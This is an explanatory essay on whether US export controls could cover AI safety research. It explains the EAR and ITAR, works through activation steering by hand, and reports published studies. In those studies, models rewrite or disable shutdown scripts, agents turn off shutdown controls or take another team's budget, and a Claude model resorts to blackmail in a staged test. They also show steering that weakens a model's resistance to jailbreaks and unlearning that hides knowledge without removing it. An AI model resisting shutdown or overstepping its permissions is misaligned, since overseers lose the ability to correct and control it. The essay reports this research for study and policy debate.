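# Export controls and AI safety research on interpretability, steering and agent robustness

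## How knowledge can be an export, and why the question now reaches AI safety research

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments use such laws mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from states and groups they distrust. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the broadest set of these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *General Information*, the opening part of the EAR, lists the main purposes as national security, foreign policy and the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. It also mentions preventing a drain of scarce commodities from the country.

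Export controls cover know-how as well as hardware because a country that cannot buy a precision machine tool may still be able to build one if somebody supplies the drawings, the tolerances and a few weeks of an experienced engineer's time. Sharing controlled know-how by phone without a license can therefore break the law, just as shipping the machine without one can.

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent harm from them. Nearly everything it produces is knowledge, such as papers, code, measurements and techniques. Whether any of this could need an export licence depends on legal terms that most AI researchers have never had to learn.

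### Two sets of US rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern military items and their technical data. The State Department administers the ITAR and maintains the U.S. Munitions List, which lists what they cover. According to *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the department can bring a new article under the ITAR if the article provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage". The foreign buyer's intended use, civilian or military, does not by itself determine whether the article is covered. Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, a copy of the ITAR's general provisions, shows that an exporter needs the department's approval for any defence article unless an exemption applies, and that an American manufacturer of such articles generally has to register even if it never sells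 them abroad.

The EAR take in most of what is left. People usually describe them as the rules for "dual-use" items, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. That is a nickname and not a legal test. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explains, the EAR also apply to purely civilian goods and to some military goods that do not warrant control under the ITAR. (AI researchers use "dual-use" more loosely still, for any finding that can serve protection or harm, whether or not an army would want it.)

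According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. The exceptions are items that another agency exclusively controls and some exclusions, mainly for published information and research intended for publication. But an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence, and only a relatively small percentage of exports need one. Much confusion about export law comes from equating being subject to the EAR with needing a licence.

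### Lists, numbers and licences

A control list sets out the items for which a government may require a licence, usually by technical specification. Many countries base theirs on lists agreed with other countries, for instance through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The American list for dual-use items is the Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

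The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how to read an entry's number. In 3A001, the 3 is the category, electronics, one of ten that run from nuclear materials to aerospace. The A is the group, equipment and components; the other groups are test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The last three digits indicate the reason for the control, and numbers from 000 to 099 mean national security. Similarly, 4E980 is in the computers category and the technology group, and is controlled for crime control reasons. It covers the know-how for developing, producing or using the items listed under 4A980.

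That last example also shows how controls on knowledge usually work, with the entry for a technology depending on an entry for another item. In a 2026 backgrounder on AI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the international version of the rule, under which technology is controlled only when it is "required" for a listed item to reach or exceed the performance that put the item on the list. Knowledge that is merely useful, or that serves many purposes equally well, normally fails this test. SIPRI includes basic machine-learning algorithms in this group, even where a finished model built with them would itself be controlled.

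Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations.

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export or set of exports. Exporters use a chart to check whether an item's number and destination country mean they need one. Some licence requirements depend instead on the recipient or the purpose, and these can apply even to unlisted items, such as those going into a chemical weapons programme. BIS can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence for named transactions, by sending what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter.

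### A conversation in an office

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco has developed a new, unpublished method for changing how a language model behaves. She explains it at a whiteboard to a colleague who was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and works in the United States on a temporary visa. Has she exported anything?

Whether sharing knowledge with the colleague counts as an export depends first on the colleague's citizenship or immigration status. Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list students, scholars, researchers and tourists among those the rules cover. Telling something to a permanent resident inside the country is not an export, but this colleague has only a visa, so the question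 remains open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. The information may take any form, including speech, diagrams and formulae. "Development" includes work done before a product exists, such as design research and design concepts. Changing the design of an existing item legally creates a new item, so know-how for the changed design counts as know-how for the new item. If a model is an item, a method for redesigning one could plausibly be technology under this definition.

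There also has to be a "release", the legal term for the moment when technology passes to a foreign person. This can happen through an oral or written exchange, or through letting someone inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology. The limits of this definition have become important in AI. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not one either. Letting a foreign person walk past the whiteboard might well not be a release, but spending twenty minutes explaining its contents to them would be.

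Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The same applies to source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not to object code, the form that a computer runs. For this colleague the country is Canada, because the EAR go by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter on this point. According to *Key Definitions*, a Boston College compliance guide, a release under those rules counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. If the method were military technical data, the researcher would have exported it to China as well.

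She did not necessarily need a licence. If the method is not "required" for something on the Commerce Control List, it is probably EAR99 and she can discuss it freely with a Canadian. If it is on the list, the chart may require a licence for some nationalities and not others, so she could need one for only some of the people listening to the same explanation.

Whether she intends to publish has to be settled first, and for research it often decides the case. If she does, the company has left her free to do so, and researchers ordinarily publish work of this kind, then it counts as fundamental research and falls outside the EAR, no matter who is at the whiteboard. If the company has decided to keep the method to itself, the method is subject to the EAR from that decision onward, even if the method and the conversation are exactly the same.

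If she had emailed her notes to a colleague in Toronto, that would have been an export in the everyday sense, and the same questions about publication and listing would follow. Governments find either kind of transfer hard to detect. SIPRI points out that transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models almost always lack a physical form, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. It adds that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

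### Classification and trade secrecy

Two other bodies of law keep knowledge from spreading, and both get mixed up with export control.

When a government classifies information, it denies access to everyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know, including its own citizens. Export controls restrict access by nationality and place, so the researcher in the example could have explained her method to any American. Classification ordinarily applies to information that the government produces, owns or controls, while export law can also apply to notes that a private company made with its own money. The two overlap in the ITAR, whose definition of technical data, in the eCFR's *Technical data*, covers classified information about defence articles as well as unclassified blueprints and instructions. The definition excludes scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

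A company may choose to keep a method as a trade secret because the method is worth money, and it can sue people who steal it. Trade-secret law doesn't require the company to get official permission before giving the method away. American criminal law treats trade-secret theft separately from export violations and from espionage involving defence or classified information. The list of related offences in Lexaris' copy of the ITAR has different statutes for each.

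Publication affects classified information, trade secrets and export-controlled technology differently. A classified document remains classified after it leaks, while a trade secret permanently loses its protection when its owner publishes it. Unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once its owner makes it public without restriction, with narrow exceptions that include some encryption software and computer files for making guns. This creates an odd incentive for AI companies. A company that publishes a safety technique gives up the trade secret but is free of the export rules for that technique. If it withholds the technique, perhaps because its staff think it dangerous, it keeps the secret but remains subject to the export rules.

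### Why AI safety research

Military demand is one reason the question has come up now. SIPRI reports that states and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software, data and models for use in military and security systems, while governments remain unsure how their existing control lists apply to AI. Another reason is that the US government has already applied export controls to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review describes the letter as imposing a licence requirement on the models themselves. The letter did not name any research finding, but safety research studies how such models work and how to change what they do, so a government that treats the models as sensitive has some reason to ask about the research.

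The findings at issue come from a few lines of work. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, produce its behaviour. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request.

Other work concerns agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Persistence is an agent's tendency to keep pursuing its task, or to keep operating, despite obstacles, interruption or correction. Robustness is the ability of a model or agent to behave as intended under attack or in unusual conditions.

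Much of this matters more because of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's learned parameters (the "weights") and apply a published technique to the inside of the model without asking the company that trained it.

Understanding how a model's safeguards work may help people strengthen them or remove them, and those who agree on this still disagree about how to handle such knowledge. Supporters of legal control hold that some findings would help hostile states or attackers enough that governments should require a license to transfer them abroad. Supporters of openness hold that safety findings protect people only if researchers everywhere can read, test and use them, and that the law should not restrict them. Supporters of restraint by researchers want researchers to judge the risks of their own findings and, where necessary, delay publication, leave out details or share them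 only with a limited group, without waiting for instructions from a licensing office.

They disagree on four questions. Does current export law cover findings of this kind? Judging by the June 2026 order, how would the government use its powers over AI? How did earlier attempts to control research in cryptography and other fields turn out? And does publishing a finding about how AI systems work or fail help attackers or defenders more?

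## What the research finds, and how the same finding can serve opposite ends

All four questions depend on what the findings are and what a person who reads one can do with it.

AI companies design the procedure that trains a model, but they don't choose what the model learns from it. Running the procedure over a huge amount of text produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone can explain about how they do it. They worry about the gap because safety measures based only on a model's behaviour can miss deception.

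Much of this work only explains what a model does, but steering also lets people change it. The basic steering method is simple enough to do on paper.

### Steering, worked by hand

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation for a token at any one layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space with one dimension for each number. Researchers have found that many behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. The most common way to find such a direction and use it has four steps:

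1. Collect examples in which the model shows some behaviour, and matching examples in which it does not.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of v to its activation h at that layer: h′ = h + αv.

The number α (alpha) sets how hard to push. The model's learned parameters stay as they were.

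Suppose the behaviour is a cheerful tone and the model's activations consist of only two numbers. Two cheerful answers give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Two flat answers give (0, 3) and (2, 5), which average to (1, 4). Subtracting the flat average from the cheerful one gives v = (4, −2).

Suppose a new prompt's activation is (3, 3), halfway between the two averages. With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (3, 3) + (2, −1) = (5, 2), the cheerful average, so the answer should be cheerful. Using the same vector but changing the sign of α to get −0.5 gives (3, 3) − (2, −1) = (1, 4), the flat average. With α = 3, the activation is (15, −3), far from anything the model produces on its own, and real models steered that far tend to write nonsense.

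The vector can also measure how far an activation lies in the cheerful direction. To get the score, each number in the activation is multiplied by the matching number in v and the results are added. The cheerful average scores 16, the midpoint 6 and the flat average −4, so a program that flagged scores above 6 would be a crude cheerfulness detector. The small calculation that gives v therefore provides a tool for producing, suppressing or detecting a behaviour.

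### What happened when researchers tried it

Steering works less neatly in real models than in the example. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The behaviours included using double spaces, talking like a pirate, being neurotic, flattering the user, deceiving the user and imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out its opposite or something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples per behaviour, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance. For comparison, Bas and Novak also prompted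 the model to act out each behaviour.

For personality traits and "misalignment" behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, steering did slightly better than telling (90.8 against 87.9 and 71.3 against 69.4, respectively). It did far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and also fell well short for stock characters such as the pirate (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply facts, so steering a model towards Marie Curie does not provide the details of what she discovered.

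Steering also damaged the text. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the model was given instructions instead, and relevance was 44.0, compared with around 80. Trait scores rose with α at first and then dropped. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two averages had almost no correlation with how well a behaviour could be steered (−0.045). Using more examples helped because the resulting vectors could be applied more strongly before the text deteriorated.

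Bas and Novak call their results on misalignment "alarming" and draw two conclusions: developers could build monitors that detect when a model drifts towards such behaviour, and people with access to a model's activations could use the same directions to undo its safety training. The second conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, or making things up, but its advantage across the misalignment behaviours as a group was under two points. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, α, those behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner than the pirate personas and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly a trait showed, not whether the model would comply with a dangerous request.

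Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, come closer to testing that, and their initial aim was harmless. Chat models often refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and any company would like to reduce this "overrefusal". Goyal and Daumé built steering vectors to reduce it by five methods in four open-weight models, using 256 training examples and including some meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. They then gave the steered models harmful requests, both with and without a "jailbreak" in front, which is text designed to get a request past a model's safeguards.

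The table shows the scores before and after steering with the difference-of-averages method. A score of 1 is best in every column.

| Model | Answers innocent requests | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
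| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Every model got worse in the last column, though a developer who checked only the first two would probably have been happy with all of them except perhaps Llama 3B. The other methods also made results in that column worse, to varying degrees. Even the method that removes the part of the vector pointing along genuine refusal lowered Llama 8B's score on jailbroken requests by 0.25.

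Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations in one of the models to find out why. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering the model to answer harmless requests more readily therefore also makes it readier to answer the jailbroken ones. They saw a similar pattern when they steered models to rely more on documents supplied with a question. The models did so, but irrelevant documents also misled them more often.

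In the experiment, a change meant to make the model more useful unintentionally made it less safe. All four models are small by current standards, and Goyal and Daumé leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way.

Researchers can also apply steering directly to a safety problem. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested a very small open-weight model on scenarios in which somebody shuts down either the model or some other process. The model could answer STOP (accept the shutdown) or KEEP (leave the process running). No process was actually running, and Davaripour measured only which answer the model gave the higher probability.

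For each of 24 training scenarios, Davaripour calculated which small change in the activation would most raise the model's score for KEEP over STOP. The vector is the average of those changes rather than of examples, so it points towards KEEP. Davaripour used negative multiples of it to push the model towards STOP. By the arithmetic above, a positive multiple should push towards KEEP, though Davaripour did not report trying it.

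A separate classifier first checked whether a prompt was about shutdown. If it was, and the model leaned towards KEEP, the program tried five strengths from weakest to strongest. It used the first one that changed the answer to STOP without pushing the model away from both valid answers. If none worked, it left the answer unchanged.

Steering changed very little when Davaripour tested it on 192 new scenarios, each shown twice with the answers in opposite orders. The classifier caught 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios, and in 84 cases from these the model leaned towards KEEP. Steering changed two of those 84 answers and none of the answers in the 192 control cases, which had nothing to do with shutdown. In both changed cases the model had already chosen STOP when the answers came in the other order, so these were probably close calls. Davaripour acknowledges that another method given the same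 five attempts might have done as well, but did not test this. The result is decent evidence that steering can leave unrelated answers alone, but the evidence that it can make a model accept shutdown is weak.

### Agents that keep going

Choosing KEEP in a quiz is very different from an agent using tools to interfere with its own shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the best-known test of such interference, which the research group Palisade Research ran in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100.

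The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour. The model had a task to finish and a warning that something would interrupt it, but no one had told it whether to prioritise finishing the task or allowing the interruption. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda made this argument in a July 2025 reply to the Palisade study. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises the follow-up work as showing that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the resistance.

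The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain all of the resistance to shutdown. Palisade later rewrote the instructions to say that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else. According to Chin, resistance then generally fell, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with its shutdown about 90 percent of the time.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid the ambiguity. They gave ten models seven office-style computing jobs, such as saving a long training run before a cost-control system ends it. Each job had an official method and a shortcut, which was forbidden in most versions of the job. In the training-run job the shortcut was to disable the shutdown controls, and in another it was to take budget from a different team without approval. The experiment therefore counted a broader range of behaviour than persistence in the face of shutdown. A program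 checked the state of the system afterwards, so the main results did not depend on the models' accounts of their own conduct.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, with rates of about 17 percent each. The other eight models took it in 2.2 percent of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official route, which left the shortcut as the only way to finish, raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the official fixes did not cover a budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job undone.

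Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could clearly trace 83 cases of rule-breaking to a shortcut taken to complete the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route first. That looks much more like persistence at the task than a plan to escape control, and the researchers report finding no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, adding a reminder of the policy to the prompt reduced shortcuts in blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving the model an approved way to report that it was stuck reduced them by the same amount.

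This stubbornness is hard to remove because people want it. As Chin points out, an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for any long project. If a test fails or a file is missing, the agent should find a way around the problem. A stop command also keeps the agent from finishing its task, but the agent should obey it. The agent therefore has to distinguish human correction from obstacles, and a goal such as "finish the analysis" does not include that distinction.

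Chin takes one possible answer from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An agent has good reason to accept correction only if it is unsure it has understood its goal, because then the person correcting it may know better. Training also seems to help. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the rate at which a Claude model resorted to blackmail in one staged test from 65 percent to 19 percent, partly by training it on stories about well-behaved AI. Later Claude models scored at or near zero on that test, but Anthropic found other unwanted behaviour in new models.

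Palisade's researchers have suggested that training on maths and programming, which rewards a correct final answer, also teaches models to get round obstacles. If they are right, the same training may make agents both good at hard tasks and resistant to shutdown. A company could then use a study of shutdown resistance to make agents easier to shut down or better at finishing hard tasks.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

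Companies already use interpretability to monitor their models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The easiest way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

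Written reasoning may be becoming a worse source of evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who want to catch a problem have to look at the activations.

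Lindsey's team at Anthropic has changed its priorities partly for this reason. It used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, and it now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have proved workable, and Anthropic uses them as the basis for monitors it runs on models in production. The team does not yet think they are reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

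*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this type, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this. Because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

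The same component can serve as both a monitor and a steering tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in open-weight models. Neurons are units inside a network that each add a fixed vector to the activation when they fire. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the job, and they steered models about as well as trained vectors. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of them seemed to hide the knowledge instead. This matters to any developer who relies on unlearning as a safeguard.

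### Four kinds of research output

Research like this produces four kinds of output, which differ in how much a reader can do with them. A single project may produce all four.

General theory consists of claims about how models work or behave and the measurements behind them. It does not include anything a reader can run. For example, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that language models keep a small set of internal representations available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The finding that agents break rules more often when the official route is blocked is also general theory.

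Methods are procedures that a competent person could follow or turn into software. Examples include the four steps for making a steering vector, the design of the natural language autoencoder, and the "Jacobian lens", a technique Gurnee and colleagues used to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

Code is the software that carries out a method, along with the data needed to run it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published the code for their experiment and the records of what the agents did. Code saves the reader work and leaves fewer details to get wrong, but the reader still has to apply it to a model.

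Parameters specific to one model are the numbers a method produces for that model, such as the vector v for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and the strength α that works best. They work immediately in that model but are usually useless in any other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved Jacobian lens and released its code and the fitted lenses as separate downloads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise released both their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models. Goyal and Daumé shared their code but withheld the specific settings that could weaken a model in use.

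How hard it is to get from code to parameters depends on the model. With an open-weight model, it can take little work. Davaripour fitted a vector from 24 scenarios and ran the whole evaluation in about a minute on one graphics card, and Shone and Dunlap's neurons needed no training because they were already in the downloaded file. Outsiders can't get the parameters for a closed model such as Claude because they can't access its activations. The company that runs the model can, and so could anyone who obtained a copy of its weights.

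## The case for controlling some findings by law

No government or author appears to have proposed putting findings about interpretability or persistence on an export control list. The closest proposals mainly cover the training methods that make AI more capable and the trade secrets of AI companies. The reasons for those proposals would also apply to some safety findings, and together they make a serious case for controlling those findings by law.

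### The argument

The first argument for legal control is that publication can't be undone. An author whose harmless paper is delayed by mistake can still publish it next year, but once a dangerous paper is out, thousands of people may have copies by the evening. Publishing a technology without restriction also generally takes it outside the EAR. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to halt the development of more capable AI, but even they accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

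A finding can also be small enough to memorize. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, which reposts a news report from March 2025, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Amodei thought that spies, probably Chinese, were after them, and he wanted the US government to step in. One idea can be worth a lot. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

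Amodei was talking about secrets that make models better or cheaper, though. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of the same event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he called understanding what goes on inside models a "public good" and said Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit.

The third premise is that a rival state could build the finding into military agents. The fourth is that an author can gain by publishing a finding that does more harm than good. Suppose a paper is worth 10 to its author in reputation and job offers and 50 to everyone else, but will on average do 100 worth of harm, of which the author suffers 1. The author gains 9 by publishing, while the world as a whole loses 40. Competition makes this worse. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem,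 in which a company that holds back falls behind its competitors and the danger remains. Likewise, an author who withholds a result may see another group publish it a month later. A law that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of holding back, at least within one country.

The incentive argument supports control only for findings that do strangers more harm than good, because authors ignore benefits to strangers as well as harms. The author in the example doesn't receive the 50 either. If the expected harm were 30 instead of 100, the world would gain 30 from the paper, and most of that gain would go to people who had no say in whether it was written. Supporters of control have to show which findings do more harm than good.

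### A treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement is the most detailed plan discussed here for restricting AI research by law. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

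These limits would soon become ineffective if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. A couple of months later, it could be reached in a training run small enough that nobody has to report it. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but conclude that it is necessary in this case.

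Article VIII of the draft covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, out of the inspectors' sight;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

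An international technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

They list existing US laws that might be used to impose the restrictions, including the deemed-export rule, the ITAR and a statute that lets the government keep some patent applications secret. The deemed-export rule would not be enough by itself, because it covers only sharing with foreign persons, whereas the draft bans sharing prohibited research with anyone. Under that rule alone, an American could still teach a prohibited method to other Americans.

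The draft also has a different purpose from most export controls on AI, which usually aim to keep a country ahead of its rivals. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to stop together, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A government that borrowed their research restrictions to protect that lead would be using them for nearly the opposite purpose.

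The draft neither restricts interpretability by name nor exempts it. It permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery, but studying how a general-purpose model works is not such an application. It allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but only from the limits on training. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues make clear that they want safety research to continue. In a later stage of their plan, the world would focus on problems such as AI alignment, and one of their conditions for lifting the halt is that the alignment field has had years of success.

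Whether Article VIII covered a safety finding would therefore depend on the finding's effect. A study showing that agents break more rules when the official route is blocked would probably fall outside the ban. A training method that kept agents working through much longer tasks would probably be banned, even if its inventor had been studying shutdown. Steering is harder to classify. It doesn't change a trained model's parameters, so the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes it. But the commentary on Article VIII would extend the ban to algorithms that make a model more capable while it runs, and somebody could use steering for that.

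Researchers unsure whether their work was restricted could ask the technical body, which could also change what the restricted category covered. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the body could widen the category immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from both the United States and China. These powers would help the agreement keep up with the field, but a researcher could start a project legally and find it restricted before the paper was finished.

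### Checking who obeys

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could tell whether others were keeping to such restrictions, and deliberately leaves open which research to restrict. The paper lists 28 mechanisms, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of companies' code. It also reports that around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Much safety research would be even harder to detect, since experiments like Davaripour's need only one graphics card.

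Published work is easier to police than work done in private. Scher suggests that organisations doing controlled research could submit their results for review before publication, perhaps by an automated classifier to save time. They could also register their plans in advance, although Scher points out that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A licensing officer would find it just as hard to predict where an interpretability paper will lead.

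Scher also considers keeping algorithms from spreading. If the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on what the open research community knew, which would perhaps be several months behind. This would delay a secret project at first, but it would give other countries no lasting assurance that the project had not caught up, because algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. The small size of a finding makes people want to control it, but also makes it likely to leak. A delay of a few months could still be worth having if defenders used it to repair something, but it would be worth very little if they also needed the withheld paper.

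*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, includes questions about how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets and how governments could promote this. Better security protects what a company has chosen to keep secret, but it would not stop a company or university from publishing.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The people who stopped would mostly be law-abiding, and if the restrictions covered safety findings, many of the people now working on safeguards would be among them. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for restricting research to suppress legitimate work, and that even well-meaning governments could damage unrestricted research by applying them badly.

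### What armies want from robust AI

Armed forces have an obvious use for AI that keeps working while someone tries to stop it. In 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called SABER that addresses part of this need. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says the ultimate aim is to ensure that troops can trust AI to complete their mission. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), adds that known weaknesses in AI models may make the Defense Department less willing to adopt them.

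SABER works by attacking the department's own machines. A "red team", a group that plays the enemy, tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise. In the second it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. Its methods include printed patterns that confuse a camera, hacking, and interference with sensors. DARPA scores the team with a formula:

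ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money the attack takes, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that reflect what matters in the exercise. Suppose each weight is one third, T and C are both 0.6, and the first attack leaves the drones with 90 percent of their normal success rate. The score is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. DARPA wanted scores to rise by 40 percent within nine months, in this case to 2.0. If the attack got no faster or cheaper, the team would have to cut the drones' success rate from 90 percent of normal to 30 percent.

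The red team's notes would be as valuable to an enemy as they are to the Pentagon. This is the best support in the record for the third premise, since it shows that knowledge of how an AI system fails is military knowledge. It is weaker support for controlling the findings described earlier, because the systems are so different. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants to expect small "discriminative" models, which interpret data such as camera images, and rules out large generative ones. DARPA conceded only that experience in attacking language models would have some relevance.

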